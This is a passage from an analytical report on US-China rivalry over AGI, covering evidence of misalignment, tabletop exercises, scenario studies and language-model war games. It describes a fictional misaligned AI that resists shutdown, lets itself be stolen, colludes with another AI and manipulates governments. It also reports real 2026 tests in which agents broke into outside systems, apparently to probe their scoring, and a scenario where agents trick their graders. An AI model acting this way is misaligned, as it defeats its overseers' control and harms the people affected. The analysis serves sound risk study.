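At a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to stop together. Above 30 per cent, a government no longer wants to race if its rival stops. It still does badly if it stops alone, so it needs some assurance that its rival will stop too. It needs less assurance the more dangerous the AI appears.

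But this works only if both governments believe the evidence. If Washington puts the danger at 10 per cent and Beijing puts it at 80, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing will then race too, because it scores 12 by racing and 4 by stopping. In the AI Futures Project's Optimal China game, a worried Chinese government had much the same problem.

### Why evidence may not be enough

Evidence of misalignment is likely to be disputed. A deceptive model will try to pass its developers' tests, and a suspicious result may have a harmless explanation. People who want to continue can point to that explanation, and they may be right.

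A warning from a rival is even easier to doubt, because a country that is behind has a reason to call for a pause whether or not the danger is real. Suppose American leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the newest AI is misaligned. They expect Beijing to warn them nine times out of ten if it has found real evidence of this, and six times out of ten if it hasn't but wants to catch up. A Chinese warning should raise their estimate only to about 27 per cent. If Beijing would bluff only one time in 20, the same warning should raise it to about 82 per cent. Beijing could make its warning more credible by doing something it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as shutting down its own best system or letting American experts examine it. But an inspection might reveal secrets, and the Americans might suspect that Beijing had another system elsewhere.

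Governments may also agree about the danger and still not trust each other to stop. Each may believe that its own researchers are more careful, so stopping would leave the most dangerous work to the side more likely to get it wrong. Evidence of the danger could then give each government a reason to go faster. Alphabet's player reasoned similarly in the Singapore game of Intelligence Rising, where he began work on AGI because he thought an outside company might build it anyway.

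Finally, the evidence may become convincing only after the best time to cooperate has passed. In Robot Insurgency, a week is enough for the agents to spread worldwide, and the United States could also begin a confrontation with China in that time.

### Clear and ambiguous evidence in the exercises

The cases differ in how clearly the players or characters could see that an AI was misaligned or out of control.

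| Case | Evidence about the AI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | None about a particular system, only general worries about AGI | Participants split between competing with China and seeking an entente |
| Intelligence Rising | Ambiguous, with dice deciding whether a system was safe | No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns |
| AI 2027 | Ambiguous, with several warning signs but no proof | The committee votes six to four, for slowing down in one ending and against it in the other |
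| Cyber Surprise | Ambiguous, with a runaway AI as one of three possible culprits | Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures |
| Robot Insurgency, first turn | Ambiguous, with no known attacker | The advice depended on whom participants blamed |
| Robot Insurgency, second turn | Clear | All four groups wanted to cooperate with China |
| Washington exercise based on AI 2027 | Clear | The players shut AI down internationally, but too late |

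Ambiguous evidence did not reliably bring rivals together in any of these cases. It sometimes divided people within one government, and in Cyber Surprise it coincided with calls to attack. Both times the evidence was clear, it led to cooperation or at least a wish for it. But in both of those cases the AI had already escaped and was doing harm, so urgency may have mattered as much as certainty. None of the exercises in the table gave players conclusive proof that an AI was misaligned while its developers could still switch it off, which is when a pause would be most useful.

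The AI Futures Project's Plan A game comes closest, because its pause began in time and held, but the American government in the game already wanted a pause at the start. Overall, the cases suggest that a common danger can bring rivals together, since people who are certain that an AI is attacking everyone want their rival's help. The cases give much less support to the idea that early, disputed signs of misalignment would persuade a government to give up a lead.

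### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents did break into real systems in 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

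OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, about as long as attribution takes in Robot Insurgency. RAND's participants might have expected the company that ran the agents to be the one to identify them. But much less was at stake than in the game, where people had died and officials were considering a military response to China. Anthropic's case is less reassuring because at least three months passed between the earliest of those tests and the disclosure.

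Governments could be sure that AI agents had entered systems they were not supposed to enter, but not what this implied about more advanced AI. In the terms of the table above, the break-ins were clear evidence of an incident but ambiguous evidence of misalignment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. One official might see this as a warning that agents will ignore limits to reach a goal, and another as a testing failure that better isolation would fix.

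### Whether the break-ins led to the US–China channel

In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. Their commitments are almost the same, although the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council refers to AI. Neither government's description mentions the break-ins.

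According to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks during Trump's visit to China in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued the talks as a source of insight into China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities. His article appeared on 11 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A government can therefore want to discuss AI safety with a rival partly to learn about the rival.

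The incident channel is more likely to have been a response to the break-ins, because the two governments agreed on it afterwards. They agreed on it as part of a wider economic bargain. China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, lists the AI agreement among the results of trade consultations held from 20 to 23 September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade teams, also held the first session of the AI dialogue during that round.

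The closest documented link is a remark by Bessent. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he named uncontrollable autonomous AI agents among the critical threats that later talks might cover. He also mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. So at least one of the lead negotiators had rogue agents in mind by September. The break-ins may have prompted this concern or made an existing one more urgent, but nobody has published evidence that they caused the agreement.

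### The channel by December

On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media, quotes his speech. He said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, and he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

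A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one. A low threshold would require governments to report embarrassing failures at their own companies, including many that turned out to be harmless. With a high threshold, a warning might arrive only after the agents had spread. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the threshold is hard to set. American AI agents had attacked a company that does much of its business in the United States, so Washington might not have considered the incident Beijing's concern.

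UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. No one appears to have publicly confirmed by early December that it took place or that the channel was working. RAND's participants had wanted a back channel that both sides already knew how to use. The governments had agreed to create one, but had not shown that either could send a warning through it that the other would believe.

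The two countries could make warnings easier to believe by agreeing in advance what evidence should accompany them, such as copies of an agent's code and records of its actions. Talks about testing could help earlier, when developers still control their systems but the evidence is disputed. In the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next discuss the duties developers must meet before releasing a system. If the two countries used similar tests, a worrying result in one would mean more to officials in the other.

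Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how compliance would be monitored. Bessent made clear that the competition would continue, and the United States had added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said people must watch some bad elements. A president with this view may welcome warnings about escaped agents but still see little reason to give up an American lead.

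The United States and China have also been slow to develop channels for more familiar dangers. In September, China disclosed that the two countries' armed forces were working on a memorandum to prevent military accidents. It was still unfinished by early December, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay to disagreements within the American administration. The armed forces nevertheless held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, then met in Shanghai to discuss reducing the risk of unsafe encounters. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

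## Other written scenarios of AGI and great-power conflict

The two endings of *AI 2027* branch from the same balance between the United States and China. Other scenarios vary more conditions, including how many countries or companies reach AGI, how far ahead the leader is, whether anyone can control the AI and whether a treaty comes in time. The four works below all come from North America or Europe, so they show Chinese leaders as Western authors imagine them.

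### RAND's eight futures

For the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues drafted scenarios from existing literature, then revised them after testing them in interviews with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They looked for scenarios with the largest effects, including unlikely ones, so the number that involve conflict doesn't indicate how likely conflict is. They sorted the scenarios by who gains from AGI and by whether one actor leads or several race closely.

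| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling permanently behind as the American lead in AI grows. American restrictions on advanced chips also keep it from many of the economic benefits of AI. Worried about economic strangulation and losing control at home, its leaders decide to act while they still can, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. They label the future "War", but the story ends at the threat, with a warning that the conflict could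 spiral out of control. They don't explain how AI development halts, though presumably the fighting would destroy Taiwan's chip plants or cut them off.

China's decision rests on two beliefs. One is that AGI will be decisive, and Pavel and colleagues think this belief could cause a conflict even if it is wrong. The other is that controlling a few critical points, such as Taiwan's chip plants, would be enough to hold back American AI. If that control isn't enough, Pavel and colleagues expect AGI to spread to many actors, which would probably prevent this war but create other dangers.

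Mushroom Cloud Computing acknowledges that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. The paper also cites the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities, as evidence that states will take military risks to keep a rival from a transformative technology. These precedents fit its scenario less well than Japan's does, because in both a strong country attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. In the scenario, the country that is behind would be challenging a stronger, nuclear-armed one.

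The New '90s begins from a similar position. The United States controls the most advanced AGI and China is more than a year behind, possibly because of export controls. There is no war, because Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it. Scenarios that begin with a large American lead can therefore end in a Chinese attack or in American dominance, depending on their assumptions about China's response.

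In Cold War 2, neither country has a lead. Both build roughly equivalent AGI while trying to deny each other the means to do so. The danger is an accident, because both sides deploy autonomous drones, ships and submarines during disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea. War does not break out, but the rivalry leaves little room for cooperation on safety.

### The treaty that both sides evade

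The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign it and then evade it because the possible advantage is too great to give up, though the treaty still slows them down. Because the monitoring is patchy, each government also looks for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or unusually fast economic growth. Either could openly break the treaty at any time.

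RAND's interviewees saw a simpler version, in which fear of AGI led to strict regulation and development stopped. In the published version, development only slows, and both sides cheat. Even a slowdown requires the accident to happen early enough for governments to react, and AGI to remain so expensive that only a few actors can build it. If AGI were cheap, the result would be closer to The Wild Frontier, where companies, criminals and political radicals all have it and no treaty between two governments could contain it.

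### Escalation as a yes-or-no question

*The future of AI* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The team began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine, treating each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into types.

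One of the nine factors is an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations counts the rivalry as escalating if both governments have launched big projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage, for example by investing more than US$10 billion or nationalising companies. The typical path to escalation has three conditions:

- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
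- The United States is less than a year ahead of China.
- No international treaty restricts the most powerful systems.

The team ruled out every future with an escalating rivalry but no such speedup, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations. They reasoned that AI would probably not become a high enough priority for national security without those gains. This rule may be too strict, because many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game wanted to attack a Chinese system whose main strength was repairing software.

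The condition about the American lead also seems to conflict with Mushroom Cloud Computing. The Centre thinks a large lead could reduce the competitive pressure that feeds an arms race, whereas the RAND paper argues that a growing lead could drive China to attack. However, the Centre uses escalation to mean an arms race, while the RAND paper uses it to mean an attack. In a close race, each government has a reason to spend more. A country that has fallen too far behind to catch up gains less from spending, and force may start to look like its only option. This fits the Centre's view that if China moved against Taiwan mainly to control chip production, it would probably do so as a last resort, out of fear of falling behind.

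In the Plateau scenario, the rivalry loses its importance because AI progress slows. Companies run short of high-quality data, and their AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. By early 2027 the American and Chinese governments are still in a trade war, but talk of an AI arms race has largely faded because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military edge.

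The two endings of Plateau depend on whether one company's last, enormous training run succeeds. If it brings only modest gains, investors lose interest and AI becomes an ordinary, useful technology. If it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a comparable model, and in December 2027 a group of researchers removes that model's safeguards. Criminals then use it to hack on a huge scale. Governments often do nothing when the victims are in a rival country, and relations between the major powers worsen. Yet the United States, the European Union and China all eventually pass similar laws against publishing the most powerful models.

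The slowdown in Plateau begins in 2026. Actual AI progress has been slower than in *AI 2027* but has not stalled, so this premise is less plausible now than when the Centre chose it.

The Centre's European perspective shows most clearly in its warning that whoever controls chips, data centres and models could threaten the economic security and sovereignty of everyone else, the EU in particular. In one ending of another scenario, Big AI, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. A European government could lose out in such a future even without a war between the United States and China.

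### What a middle power looks for

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on the same problem in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios used. Participants received them in advance in a background paper, so the scenarios reflect what the organisers wanted officials to consider rather than choices that officials made.

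Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of AI progress with two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They developed five of these, favouring extreme futures that governments tend to neglect. They expect AGI to lead almost immediately to superintelligence, because its owner could run many fast copies in parallel, so they left out futures that stop at AGI. This excludes the period in which most of RAND's futures are set.

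Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the confrontation between states in a scenario called Hypercompetition. In one version, the American and Chinese governments have each merged their countries' AI companies into a national project, and each controls a superintelligence. Neither struck first because neither was sure enough of its lead or of surviving a counterattack, and now neither can be confident of defeating the other. The result may be a stable standoff, especially if the AIs advise both governments accurately about their shared interest in peace. Miscalculation could also lead to a catastrophic war, most likely early on, before the balance has settled.

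In the other version, five companies have superintelligence: two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. Their leaders care less about national power than politicians do, but some are reckless or hold extremist views. The companies can influence their governments and may control their armed forces, so a commercial rivalry could turn into a war.

If only one actor controls a superintelligence, tyranny is a greater concern than war, because nobody can resist that actor. If nobody controls it, Cass-Beggs and da Mota regard the AI itself as the enemy. They also see a risk of great-power conflict before AGI. For example, an AI that could locate mobile nuclear missiles might undermine deterrence by letting one country destroy another's weapons before they could be used.

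A country like Canada can't decide who wins the race, so it needs measures that would help in many futures. The report suggests stronger cyber defences, emergency plans for dangerous AI and copies of essential information that would survive an internet shutdown. It also recommends that other governments start building agreements the leading AI powers could join later. Some problems are hard for a country to solve alone. Adopting too little AI may leave it behind economically and militarily, while adopting too much may make it vulnerable to failures and lead it to gradually hand over its decisions to AI. Any country that slows down by itself also risks losing ground to those that don't.

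The report suggests that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international organisation controlled the most powerful AI. Its members would include rival military powers, each able to threaten retaliation if another tried to seize the system. The arrangement would give smaller countries some protection, but the United States and China would have to share the technology that each most wants to keep from the other.

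### Rival companies and rival AIs

The Canadian scenarios give middle powers few ways to influence the two leading countries. Middle powers have more leverage in the variant of *AI 2027* that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, because they can run a superhuman AI themselves. The two main changes from the original story are that OpenBrain's American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it, and that OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, resists shutdown.

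Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its aims, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with DeepCent's AI, later called Deep-2. In late October 2027, the US president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. In the original scenario, shutting it down left the United States with a much weaker AI. Here, the country can turn to Elara-3, a trustworthy model from Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph by then. Even so, the United States briefly falls behind China.

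Agent-4 then publishes its own model weights and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the US government shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help their countries keep up. The United States responds by offering 15 per cent of its AI computing power to governments that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. The closest US allies accept, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4.

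On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are inclined to ignore the threats because governments normally fear retaliation, but Elara-3 persuades them that the AIs influencing Russia and China do not. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. This denies Agent-4 and Deep-2 the world war they had hoped to exploit, and they approach Elara-3 for a deal.

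The three AIs divide up outer space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. As in the Slowdown ending, the private bargain comes with a public treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI, and only the White House hears about both. Governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power until there are enough new chips to run that AI. American and Chinese officials hardly negotiate with each other.

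The bargain depends on how much the American side fears war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. If the United States and its allies would keep all of space after a failed takeover, and cared only about their expected share, they would refuse the deal, because a 90 per cent chance of everything is worth more than a guaranteed quarter. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths that even a failed takeover would cause, and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything.

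The author admits that the treaty might just as plausibly have collapsed. The AIs would then have attempted a takeover, and a world war would have followed. He chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in his organization's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out.

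### The premises that lead to war

Great powers come close to war in all three works by RAND, CIGI and the AI Futures Project, but none of the works follows such a war to its end. How close the states come depends largely on a few assumptions.

The most important factor is whether leaders believe AI will give one country a decisive military advantage. In Plateau they stop believing this, and the arms race fades even though the two governments remain hostile. Where they believe it, a country that is losing has a reason to attack if it thinks force can still change the result. China thinks so in Mushroom Cloud Computing, while in The New '90s it is already too weak. If the two countries are about equal, as in Cold War 2 and Hypercompetition, each has less reason to attack deliberately, and peace depends more on avoiding accidents and misjudgements.

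A treaty helps to the extent that each side can check what the other is doing. In The Corked Bottle, the signatories can't do this, so both cheat. In the AI Futures Project's variant, inspectors can see that data centres are switched off, though the shutdown does great damage to the economy. Restraint after the first attack also matters, since a larger American response to the Iranian strike could have started the war that Agent-4 wanted.

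Misaligned AIs affect the risk of war differently across these scenarios. In the variant, they push countries towards war until a bargain suits them better, while in the Race ending of *AI 2027* they keep the peace between the United States and China.

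## Controlled games about an AI weapon, played by experts and by language models

In a written scenario, the author decides what follows from each assumption. Controlled experiments can test whether people would react that way by repeating the same crisis under varied conditions, which AGI exercises rarely do. None of the controlled games below involves AGI, but one tests whether facts about an AI system change what experts recommend in a US–China crisis. Others use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players. If models chose much as people do, organisers could repeat an AGI exercise thousands of times at little cost.

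### A misfire near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game set in 2026, in which an American carrier strike group faces many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players were 214 experts with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia. They formed 48 teams, each playing National Security Council officials who advise the president. The president had given them three priorities, in order of importance: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

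The game has two moves. In the first, the team recommends rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well the crew had trained to use it. By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Some teams then responded to a China that wanted to escalate, and others to one that wanted to keep the status quo. These three features had two settings each, which made eight versions of the crisis, with an average of six teams per version.

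China's posture had a statistically detectable effect on what the experts chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect of accuracy or training. The experts may also have distrusted a new weapon regardless of its specifications. The result is still a useful warning for designers of AGI exercises, who put a lot of work into describing what an AI can do. In this game, information about the rival affected players' choices more than information about the technology. The comparison is limited because an accurate weapon might help in one clash at sea, while many players of AGI exercises expect the winner's advantage to be permanent.

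In the second move, after the misfire, 94 per cent of the teams that had begun aggressively chose aggressive actions. So did 65 per cent of the teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions. The misfire may have pushed them towards force, but the second move offered different actions from the first, so the two moves are hard to compare directly.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports a series of games that used the same approach to study how AI affects crises between nuclear powers. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied how much the players knew.

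### One model playing a whole team

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the carrier game with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts, whose backgrounds came from data on the first 107 human players, and then stated the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games, ten for each version of the crisis. The models never played against the humans.

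China's posture affected all of the models' choices, accuracy affected none of them, and the crew's training affected only those of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

These counts give every action equal weight, though some matter far more than others. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 and GPT-4o to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon, but only to select targets.

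GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's three priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Perhaps it treated the order to protect American lives as a reason to shoot first. Models also chose more aggressive actions when they wrote a simulated discussion before deciding than when they gave the decision straight away. An organiser could therefore change the outcome of the game through a setting unrelated to the crisis.

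The imaginary experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This persisted when the instructions stressed that players had to reach agreement through discussion. The researchers then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, but neither description significantly changed the choices.

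This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace human players. RAND's exercises are useful largely because participants disagree, as they did in Two Moonshots over whether to race China or seek an entente. A simulated team would probably have settled on one answer and left no record of the other. These are old models, and the discussions improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the newer models' choices were no closer to the experts'.

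### Models in charge of states

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also had a language model play eight fictional countries, loosely based on real ones, against each other. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. Some runs began after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began without a crisis.

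All five models in the study escalated in some form, and most did so even after a calm start. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues caution that their prompts probably affected the results, so the results are weak evidence of how such systems would act in general.

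A preprint from King's College London, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), drew more attention. Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

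GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. In games without one, which could run for 40 turns, it mostly stopped at moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and it won six of eight. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance.

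Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the player learns that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In another, the enemy plans to overthrow the player's government. A model might escalate because of these threats even with plenty of time left. Intelligence Rising had a similar problem with attacks on the final turn, when play stops before anyone can retaliate.

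### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne's best-known result is that 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) involved tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side did so in all 21.

The figure for nuclear use may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. The program gives every option a number, which the models can't see, and a game counts if either side reaches 450, a limited nuclear strike. But two of the options above 450 are threats, so a model that threatened the enemy's cities without firing anything would count as having used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne mentions that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times. If these threats came in three separate games and nobody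 fired a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the share with actual use would be 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent.

Accidents probably raise the count as well. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. A model that chose only to threaten the enemy's forces could end up striking them. GPT-5.2 is recorded as reaching all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once.

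The figure counts games, not individual choices. The models made about 650 choices over the tournament. In a tally of how opponents reacted, Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above, leaving out those made on the last turn of a game. Last turns could add at most 42, so between 4 and 11 per cent of all choices were at this level. Nuclear use or the gravest nuclear threats came up in almost every game, but not on most turns. The other side backed down after only four of the 28 choices.

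No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, including small symbolic ones. The most accommodating thing any model did was return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. The scoring may partly explain this. The side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that makes a concession when its opponent doesn't loses territory and gains nothing for keeping the peace. Fighting reduces both sides' forces, but the score has no penalty for deaths.

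### Why the results conflict

In an exercise at George Mason University, by contrast, the human team escalated and the AI team played defensively. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes calmer simulations, in which models usually kept nuclear strikes limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. Stalemates are harder to reach under Payne's rules, because the side with more territory wins when time runs out.

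The sharpest contrast comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a country should do in 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. The models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

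| Study | Who decides | Options | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Teams of experts or simulated experts, over two moves | 21 actions | Not an option |
| Rivera and colleagues | One model running eight fictional countries, over 14 turns | 27 actions | Rare |
| Payne | Two models, or one playing itself, over as many as 40 turns | 30 actions | 20 of 21 games reached the threshold |
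| Jensen and colleagues | One model advising a real country, in a single answer | 5 actions | Under 2 per cent of answers |

Both of the last two studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer models do not explain the gap between them. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, because a small risk per decision can look alarming when they count whole games. Games in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one.

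The rest probably comes from the games themselves. A model that answers a single question has no opponent who has just escalated, no territory to win back and no deadline. The wording of the prompt matters too, though perhaps less than one might expect. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, nuclear threats and strikes rose significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. Payne went further, telling the model in one prompt that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

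The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. In a smaller test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so an organiser who used a model to play China would get answers based partly on official Chinese doctrine.

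A short list of options can also make models look less cooperative than they are. In the same smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or refuse. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most proposals for a deal between the United States and China over AGI are also conditional, so a yes-or-no question would not capture them.

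Finally, models often give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An AI team that plays defensively in one exercise, as at George Mason, might therefore not do so in the next.

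### The case against replacing human players

In the War on the Rocks article *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating games played only by language models as war games is a "category error". They see war games as a way to study how people judge and argue under pressure, whereas games between models yield data about the models. Both use war games to study nuclear crises, and they consider Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than the headlines about it.

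They are not surprised that models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Models are trained on the published texts, so they learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

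This is plausible, but it can't explain why GPT-5.2 stayed passive in games where Claude escalated, since the companies presumably trained both models on much the same strategic literature. Payne thinks training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 hold back until it faced certain defeat. Panda and Reddie credit him with a hypothesis closer to the opposite, that this training makes models escalate.

Payne believes that models could become a powerful tool for exploring crises if researchers first establish where the models reason like humans and where they don't. For a crisis over AGI, people would have to play the exercise many times so that researchers could compare the models with them, as Lamparth and colleagues did for the carrier game. The organisers would have to repeat the comparison for new models and perhaps for new scenarios, which would use up much of the saving from using models instead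 of people.

Panda and Reddie assume that humans will control any real nuclear conflict, which still seems likely in 2026. But in several AGI exercises and scenarios, leaders come to depend on AI advisers, and in the game that Mowshowitz played they handed over their decisions. This is another reason why models' behaviour may matter. An organiser could reasonably have a language model play such an adviser, because the adviser is supposed to be an AI. The model would still be a poor guide to what the president does with the advice.

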